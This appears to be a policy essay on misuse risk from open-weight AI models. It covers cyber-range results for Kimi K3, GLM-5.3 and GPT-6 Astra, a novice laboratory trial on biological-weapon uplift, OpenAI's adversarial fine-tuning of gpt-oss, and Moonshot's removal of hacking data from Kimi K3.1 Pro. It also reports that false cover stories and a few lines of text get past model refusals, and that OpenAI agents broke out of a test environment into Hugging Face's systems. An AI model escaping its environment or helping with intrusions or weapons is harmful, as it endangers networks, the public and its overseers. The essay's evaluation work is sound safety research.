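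With full information, K3 got into the first computer in 73.8% of attempts, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. Once inside the first, it had about an 87% chance of reaching the second, and about the same chance of going from there to the third. If that rate held over a chain of ten computers, K3 would reach the last one about a fifth of the time. Real networks might be harder or easier to attack than the simulated ones, and Jiang and colleagues tested only chains of three.

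Larger networks increased the work K3 had to do more than they reduced its success rate. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, its success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2% and it used 70% more tool calls. On a monitored network, the extra activity would give someone more chances to notice the attack.

GPT-5.6 Luna's last place doesn't show that open models had overtaken closed ones. Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as failures and tested no leading closed model with its safeguards off. Luna also typically stopped after 27 minutes, while the others went on for about 45. The team seems to have used K3 through an online service, so Irregular's tests are better evidence about the weights that people can download.

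### What came after K3

K3 was the best open-weight model in Irregular's multi-stage tests for only about two months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in October, Irregular found that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks, and Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a Swedish report on the same findings, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 of its attacks. The models didn't all face the same set of attacks, so these fractions show a gap but don't measure it well.

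GLM-5.3 sometimes succeeded by recalling code. In one test, Irregular told it not to use code reproduced from memory, but it repeatedly did. In another, it had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source software, and Realtid reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of its successful runs. This resembles Kambhampati's complaint that models retrieve answers instead of working them out. Such tests are therefore a poor guide to how well GLM-5.3 would do on private software, which it has never seen, but a model that remembers how widely used software works can still use that knowledge to attack it.

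The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview, a closed model from four months earlier, did so in 56. The difference could easily be chance. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests but complied with 64% of them when they came with a false cover story. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but its estimate of GLM-5.3's skill agrees with the US government's.

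Not every recent model is as capable as K3 and GLM-5.3. In November, the developer of a model called Beam tested it on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam as a capable assistant for standard, familiar attacks but unable to complete a difficult intrusion from start to finish. It also rates Beam as about level with comparable open-weight models. The results for K3 and GLM-5.3 therefore describe the most capable open-weight models.

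### Networks without defenders

UK AISI and CAISI conclude only from K3's one completion that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directs it to do so and gives it initial access to the network. This conclusion doesn't cover well-defended targets, such as a bank with a security team, and an attacker still has to get into the network first.

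Getting in can be the easy part of an attack, since criminals can try stolen passwords or trick an employee. K3 didn't need to do either in The Last Ones, so its result on the range adds little to the danger from attackers who struggle to get in. But it can help attackers who get in and don't know what to do next, because it does the part that takes an expert about 20 hours.

The absence of defenders probably matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 5% chance at each of the 32 steps of noticing the intruder and shutting them out. An intruder who makes no other mistakes would get through all 32 about 19% of the time. Combined with K3's observed 10% chance of finishing, the chance of success falls to about 2%. Getting caught would also make later attempts harder, because the team would be looking for them.

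Other features of the tests may make the open models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because it made no special effort to get their best performance. An attacker with the weights could build a scaffold for one kind of target or fine-tune the model on successful attacks. Nobody has published a test of how much either step would improve K3.

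AISI has since tested closed models on a harder range that removes some of the earlier one's simplifications. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) describes the new range, which has stronger security controls and no planned route through it, but still no human team defending the network. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to solve the range, which AISI had spent five months building.

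No open-weight model has a published result on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the lag of four to seven months held, an open model of similar skill would arrive between January and April 2027. That estimate is based on only two earlier open models, and AISI declined to assume that open models would repeat the recent jumps. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Astra results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

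### Open-weight models in defence

In July, the same month K3 came out, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company that hosts much of the world's open AI software. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese open model helped with the defence. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, said in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face turned to open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough.

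Nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the intrusion wasn't misuse. But it shows a drawback of keeping capable models behind a company's safeguards. If those safeguards can't distinguish a defender's questions about malicious code from an attacker's, they may block the defender's questions during an attack. A defender that runs a downloaded model can also keep its records of the attack to itself.

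We can't tell from one incident how much the open model helped, or whether Hugging Face would have coped without it. Hugging Face also has unusually skilled staff and is used to working with open models. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firm Graphistry, which works on defence, called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for work close to the level of the leading closed models. The same article quotes a security consultant, Jason Baker, who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking.

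A company testing its own network has one advantage over an outsider using the same model. It can give the model the network map, the list of services and the passwords, much of which the outsider has to discover first. With that kind of information, K3's success rate in Jiang and colleagues' tests rose from 15.4% to 55.7%. This advantage holds only if the company knows its own systems and the attacker hasn't stolen the details.

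Defenders also have to fix the weaknesses they find, often on systems that staff or customers are using, while an attacker can exploit a weakness at once. Haigh wants organisations to deal with serious flaws within hours instead of days. He also recommends taking services off the internet if they don't need to be there, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups, though he admits that none of this advice is new.

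AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before similar skills become available without safeguards. Z.AI also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A large bank may be able to do a good deal of this repair work in four to seven months. A small clinic without access to the closed models gets the open one on the same day as everyone else, and may have no staff who can run it.

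## A laboratory trial with novices: misuse that depends on knowledge and skill

A model can carry out most of a computer intrusion by itself, but making a biological weapon requires someone to work with living material by hand. LeCun argued that the practical expertise needed for this work is the main obstacle and that a language model can't supply it. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested how much models help by giving novices eight weeks in a laboratory, half of them with access to the best models of the time. Few people in either group finished the main tasks, and those with models finished no more often than those without. But so few finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The novices' main difficulties also had little to do with the models' planning or memory.

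### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial of 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and language models. Both groups first had four hours' training in using such models.

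The participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers chose a virus that doesn't cause disease and kept the tasks unconnected. They set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Nobody could help them, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

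The models were all closed, and at the start they included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available in the last weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. In that respect, participants were in the same position as someone using downloaded weights.

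### Nine people finished

Before the trial began, the team had chosen its main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so, and five without. In this table, a ratio above 1 means that the group with models did better:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
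| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

(Some of the percentages follow from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.)

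None of these differences is statistically significant, but the interval for the core tasks is so wide that the models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. With five completions in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, to pass the trial's significance test.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the models really do double the odds, the group with models would have had nine or ten completions on average, usually too few to detect the effect. The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

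The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis to get a more precise estimate. It suggests that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. This is weaker evidence than the main measure because the team chose the method after seeing the results. The 1.4 estimate also applies only to a single task. For the three core tasks together, the analysis estimated a gain of only 1.32-fold, whereas a 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing them all.

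People with models also got further through the work, even when they didn't finish. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without completed the stage, and those with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Someone who has more than eight weeks might turn that extra progress into a finished project, but we can't tell from the trial how often that would happen.

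The result surprised most of the people who had predicted it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. The estimates from Active Site's trial make a benefit that large unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

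### What held the novices back

To help participants assemble DNA, the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular fragments and materials, and they often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Novices couldn't easily tell good recommendations from bad ones, so getting answers faster didn't help them much.

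Lack of hands-on skill was less of an obstacle than the researchers had expected. People usually learn to grow cells from an experienced colleague, because much of the skill lies in keeping everything sterile and recognising by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices with only the internet grew cells successfully, without a teacher or a language model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because videos show the hand movements. This partly supports LeCun's view that text is a poor way to pass on practical skill.

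Troubleshooting depends on what the novice tells the model as well as on the model's knowledge. Around 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded a picture, though a picture might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice an incomplete answer or know what to ask next. But they found no clear sign that participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did better at growing cells. The participants' own reasoning ability did predict success. A score one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with nearly twice the odds of growing the cells.

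It is harder to tell whether poor organisation held anyone back. Participants kept laboratory notebooks and often worked on several tasks at once, so they had to plan their own time. But the researchers had spared them much of the organising that a real project involves, such as buying materials, equipping a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one process. The completion rates therefore don't measure how many novices could build a dangerous virus by themselves.

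### Were planning and memory the missing abilities?

The trial gives little reason to think that better planning and memory in the models would have made the main difference, although the second premise treats these abilities as necessary for serious misuse. Participants could plan each day's work themselves and look up what they had done the day before. Many needed a correct answer to a specialised question, which the models often failed to give.

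As in the invented project with five steps, help matters most at the weakest step. Of the three core tasks, novices did best at growing cells. If models had made success at that task certain and changed nothing else, the overall completion rate could have risen by a factor of at most 1.8. The other two tasks left much more room for improvement, but the models gave no visible benefit on one of them, assembling DNA. A model that chose the right materials every time could have helped there, even with no memory between sessions.

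Software may provide some of that accuracy. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences, and therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A person with downloaded weights could connect the model to such tools or fine-tune it on biological data, so its answers might become more accurate after release.

Persistent memory could still help with troubleshooting. Suppose a novice's cells die every Monday because of something the novice does on Fridays. A model given only Monday's question can't find the cause if the question leaves out that detail, but a model with a record of every session might. Scaffolds can keep such records, but only of what the novice reports or photographs. The trial didn't compare models with and without memory, so it can't show how much memory would help.

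Novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without them. This supports the second premise only if better planning or memory would have changed the result. The errors in assembling DNA suggest a different weakness, and the trial was too small to show that the models didn't help.

### Trials that grade written plans

Most earlier studies asked people to write a plan but did not test whether they could carry it out. One of these was the 2024 RAND study that LeCun had cited, which found no measurable change in risk. In that study, 15 groups of three people planned a biological attack, and each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

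Walsh (2024) thought this study and another from the same period had such serious limitations that people should use them to design better research, not treat them as conclusive. With so few groups, one unusually skilled team could hide a real effect of the models or create a false one. The models also had their safeguards on, and refusals hindered some teams. Someone who had removed the refusals from an open-weight model wouldn't have had that problem.

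Anthropic has since run its own trials with the safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the required steps. The institute listed no comparable trial at DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), all of which publish model weights.

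In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that participants using Claude Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than those with Google search or earlier models. Anthropic later tested biologists with doctorates, who did 1.97 times as well on a written virus-reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of newer models with 33 participants, the average score was 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without one, but even the best plans weren't fully workable.

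These scores are evidence that models can help people plan, though they also reflect the models' knowledge of biology. Even biologists with doctorates scored higher with a model. But the improvement doesn't translate directly into a higher chance of success. If a plan has ten parts that must all be right, a version with nine right scores 50% more than a version with six, but both fail.

Plan scores can overstate or understate what a person could do in practice. Someone who lacks the skill to do the work could fail even with a plan that has no mistakes. Similarly, participants with models in Hong and colleagues' trial got further through most stages than those without, but completed the core tasks no more often. However, a mistake that lowers a plan's score might not stop someone carrying it out, because they might notice the mistake and fix it.

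### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used several of the same models as Hong and colleagues, but its 57 novices worked only on computers. They answered biology questions or wrote code, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Models raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

Novices' accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, well above the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. The paper describes novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

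On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Expert virologists who could use the internet but not models scored 22.2%. The models usually did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting the best answers the models could give. Hong and colleagues' participants may have had the same trouble, and the hands-on work was an additional difficulty.

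One result suggests that models help novices partly by giving them access to the right information. In a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published scientific paper on which the task was based. Novices scored similarly without models (58.2%) and with them (53.4%), probably because the paper supplied much of the information that a model would otherwise have provided. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

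If the explanation is right, removing dangerous facts from a model's training data would protect best against people who don't know which document to look for instead.

### From test scores to release decisions

Developers rarely have the results of a laboratory trial when they decide whether to release a model. They usually rely on written questions, which are quicker and can be repeated with every new version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that these tests don't capture well how people misuse models in practice, by asking, trying something and asking again. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't measure whether a novice would know to ask any of its 322 questions.

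*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test of biological knowledge in which the developer asked the model each question once, without tools. The developer rated the model's effect on biological risk as limited, and says that outside evaluations supported this rating where they applied. A test of single questions can miss what a person might learn in weeks of conversation. It can also make a model look more useful than it is, because an expert wrote the questions in precise technical language that a novice wouldn't use.

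*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly concludes that publishing Code World Model, Meta's model for writing software, was unlikely to add to the risk of either biological catastrophe in Meta's framework. These are the spread of moderately harmful weapons to people with little or moderate skill and the spread of much more harmful weapons to skilled people. Meta tested the model's biological knowledge and its ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, partly with private questions about high-risk work.

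Low scores are fairly good evidence that an unmodified model won't help much, because someone who needs facts from it won't get them. They are weaker evidence once users can fine-tune the model, which is why OpenAI tried training gpt-oss on biology before releasing it. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model may answer questions better than most virologists and still not help a novice keep cells alive.

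Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how well AI labs' tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs develop bioweapons. They wrote it shortly after Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards as a precaution.

### What changes when the weights are public

Hong and colleagues tested only closed models, but open models of similar general ability, such as Kimi K2.6, have since been released. Similar general scores don't prove equal skill in biology, but it is reasonable to expect the best open models of 2026 to help a novice at least roughly as much as the closed models helped participants in 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, open or closed.

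Open models also refuse fewer dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (2026) compares how often 52 models refuse biological requests that they should refuse. All the open-weight models were in the lower half. The best, gpt-oss-120b, scored 47.1%, GLM 5.2 scored 33.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 came last overall with 5.6%. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 were also in the low range, as were several older closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so closed weights don't guarantee frequent refusals.

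When the researchers retested four closed models a few weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

Some refusals also come from the service around a model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) sent 19 models the same 141 biological research requests, and strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same safety-policy code. They therefore attribute the effect mainly to how users reached the models, not to the weights. Anyone running downloaded weights would not face the refusals that come from the service.

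More refusals don't necessarily mean better protection. Many of the requests in *RefusalBench* were harmless, and refusing them only hinders researchers. Refusals may not stop a determined person either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, even though the models were closed.

Fewer refusals save a novice time, but they don't make the answers more accurate. A model that recommended the wrong materials without refusing would have left many of Hong and colleagues' participants stuck at the same point. An expert is better able to spot the error and ask again, and so may gain more from an unrestricted model. Hong and colleagues didn't test experts, and according to the METR post, trials with expert teams would probably be much harder to run.

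Laboratory trials are also slow. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out during the trial. METR's author proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using quicker tests in between. The developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial shows they are too weak. The author says this approach doesn't work for irreversible releases. A developer that publishes weights needs the evidence beforehand, because a trial that starts after publication can only measure how much help people already have.

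## Two developers' precautions before release: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can test a model before publishing its weights, but other people will soon be running versions the developer has never seen. Two developers took different precautions against this. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could and measured the result. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the model's training. OpenAI's test is relevant to the third premise, that what is missing at release stays missing. Moonshot's results suggest how much of a dangerous skill a developer can remove while keeping the model's general ability.

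### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. The five researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore tried to change a model as an attacker would.

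OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, further training that brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. OpenAI also trained the model for skill in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. In the cybersecurity training, the model worked as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI kept the resulting versions private.

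The imagined attacker knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. By comparison, the final training run that taught Alibaba's Qwen model to reason cost about $21. OpenAI's result should therefore exceed what most misusers could have achieved at the time.

The standard was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Meta's risk thresholds. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both fields, so the researchers used o3 as a baseline. The margin in biology was narrow, because OpenAI had already treated the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025.

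### Better at biology, hardly better at hacking

The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and three open-weight models: an updated DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI partnered with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, on four further tests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
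| Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Significantly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing |

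On the long-answer test, the version that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate level of human experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed what the model could do after fine-tuning.

The model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness. o3 was one of the models available in Active Site's laboratory trial. The trial found no clear benefit for novices but was too small to rule out a moderate one.

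Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, four of them easy. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero on these.

The model solved more challenges when given repeated attempts, but the improvement was slow. Wallace and colleagues project that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Someone looking for flaws in downloaded software could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably get caught first.

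The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, gave up on promising approaches and made poor use of hints, problems that have little to do with security. The sceptics were therefore partly right about this kind of misuse for gpt-oss in August 2025. Difficulty completing long tasks was a large part of what limited the model, and OpenAI's own specialists couldn't fix it with the training methods they tried.

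This differs from the Qwen result, in which 1,000 examples more than doubled a model's score in a mathematics competition, probably because the developers had already done different amounts of training. Alibaba hadn't trained that Qwen model to reason at length, so a little training could bring out much more of its ability. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, and Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements. A weak score is therefore stronger evidence of a model's limits when the developer has already trained it heavily in the skills the test requires.

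### The decision to release

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would add at most a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They judged the marginal risk to be small and say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Besides test scores, OpenAI considers safeguards and possible routes to harm.

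SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang gave the team outside feedback, but this did not amount to approval, and OpenAI chose the tests and made the decision. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rivals that nobody had fine-tuned in the same way. This flaw counts in favour of the comparison's conclusion, because fine-tuning the rivals too would probably have made gpt-oss look less exceptional.

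### An estimate with a date on it

The "worst case" in the paper's title can only be the worst case for an attacker with the tools of August 2025. Later attackers could do more with the same downloaded weights, because the software around them and the material available for training keep improving.

OpenAI gave the model simple scaffolds, with little more than a browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better scaffolds, which track progress and divide a job among several copies of a model, had improved results in other studies. Such scaffolds could help a model that loses track of time and stops too early, because ordinary software can keep time and prompt the model to continue. If a job has ten steps and the model completes each with a probability of 0.8, it finishes the whole job about 11% of the time. A scaffold that fixes half of the failed steps raises the probability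 per step to 0.9 and the chance of finishing to about 35%.

The zero scores on the simulated networks are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A model that almost gets in and a model that is nowhere near both score zero, so these tests couldn't have detected a modest improvement from fine-tuning. They also can't show how much better the scaffold would have to be for the model to start succeeding. The tests with hints are more informative, since any success means that a person who knew the next step could supply part of what the model lacked.

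Memory could also be improved. In DyadMem, gpt-oss-120b did much better when given the right memories than when it relied on its own. Better note-keeping software could narrow that gap without changing the weights, although extra software doesn't always help.

An attacker's training data will also improve. Wallace and colleagues describe their own data as small and incomplete, and suggest that restoring documents OpenAI had filtered out might help further. Someone fine-tuning gpt-oss at the end of 2026 could also use examples written by open-weight models far stronger than any that existed when OpenAI ran its test.

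In a later experiment, in November 2026, the Israeli company A Security put seven models into its own purpose-built scaffold of four cooperating agents and had them look for flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93% of the flaws per run. GLM 5.3, also open-weight, found 86%, as did Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the closed models. A Security had created the applications for the test, so the models couldn't have seen them in training.

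DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, though these figures leave out some of the system's running costs. A Security sells this kind of testing. It also didn't run the same models without its scaffold, so we can't tell how much of the success came from that software. The experiment used newer models than gpt-oss.

AISI gives the same caution about its own tests of closed models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

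The best way to check how well OpenAI's estimate still holds would be to repeat its tests on the same gpt-oss weights with the software and training data of late 2026, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat. Until someone does, a developer can allow for later improvements in software and data only by requiring a wide margin below the danger threshold. By OpenAI's account, gpt-oss had a wide margin in cybersecurity. In biology, however, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and ChatGPT Agent had already reached the level that OpenAI treated as High.

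### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less useful to hackers. It announced the model on 23 October 2026 as an improved version of Kimi K3. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it gave K3 much more reinforcement learning, on hundreds of kinds of task.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot increased the training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public version, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

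The company then measured the effect on a test of its own. The model receives the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the finished program. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and their usual defences are switched on. To succeed, the model must take control of the program and run code of its choice within three attempts. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's scores for other open-weight models on the test, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the one for K3:

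| Model | Solved on Moonshot's internal test |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by about 48 points over K3. Without the removals, the increase would have been about 57 points, so Moonshot's precaution prevented about a sixth of it.

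Even that sixth is uncertain. The five scores match 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 successes out of 21, which suggests that the test has only 21 tasks. If so, the filtered version solved two fewer than the unfiltered one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Allowing three attempts may also hide part of the effect of removing the data. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, success rates of 90.5% and 81.0% within three attempts would correspond to about 54% and 43% on a single attempt. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that removing the data might matter more to an attacker who gets one attempt than to one who can practise on a private copy of the program.

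Meanwhile, the model's general skills improved. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. In one demonstration, the new model worked for 167 rounds on a simulated human body, which at first collapsed within seconds but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. When one method of correcting the arm movements failed, the model ran experiments on the simulator to find out why, a kind of planning that is also useful in an attack.

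### Publication and outside tests

Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it released them on Hugging Face that day. (IT之家 dates the release to 5 November in China.) The licence lets people use, change, fine-tune and redistribute the model. Its two main conditions are commercial and apply to companies with large revenues or very many users.

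The model has about 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes in a common format and about 1.4 terabytes in a heavily compressed one. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so even the compressed version would need 18 of them just to fit the weights in memory. People couldn't run it at home, but a well-funded group or anyone who can rent the chips could.

Outsiders have tested the model's general ability. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that, before the weights were released, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it above GPT-6 Astra and every other open-weight model. Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions, placed it first among open-weight models and 13th overall. Its most visible improvement over K3 was in running computer commands without errors, a basic skill for both programming and hacking.

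Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model almost always refused direct requests for help with attacks, but that its refusals were easy to get around. They tested refusals, whereas removing training data is meant to work even when a model is willing to help.

Nobody appears to have tested the removal independently. Outsiders can't fully repeat Moonshot's comparison, because the company published only the filtered version. They could still give the released model a larger set of hacking tasks under controlled conditions, as UK AISI and CAISI did with K3. They could also fine-tune it on security material and measure how quickly the skill returned. OpenAI ran a fine-tuning test of this kind on gpt-oss before release, but Moonshot hasn't reported one for K3.1 Pro. Without such a test, the 81% describes only the model as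 published, and someone with the money to train it further might recover the missing points or exceed them.

### Can a developer remove knowledge and leave planning?

The best evidence that removing dangerous material from training data can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models, with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without the text about dangerous biology that they had filtered out. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

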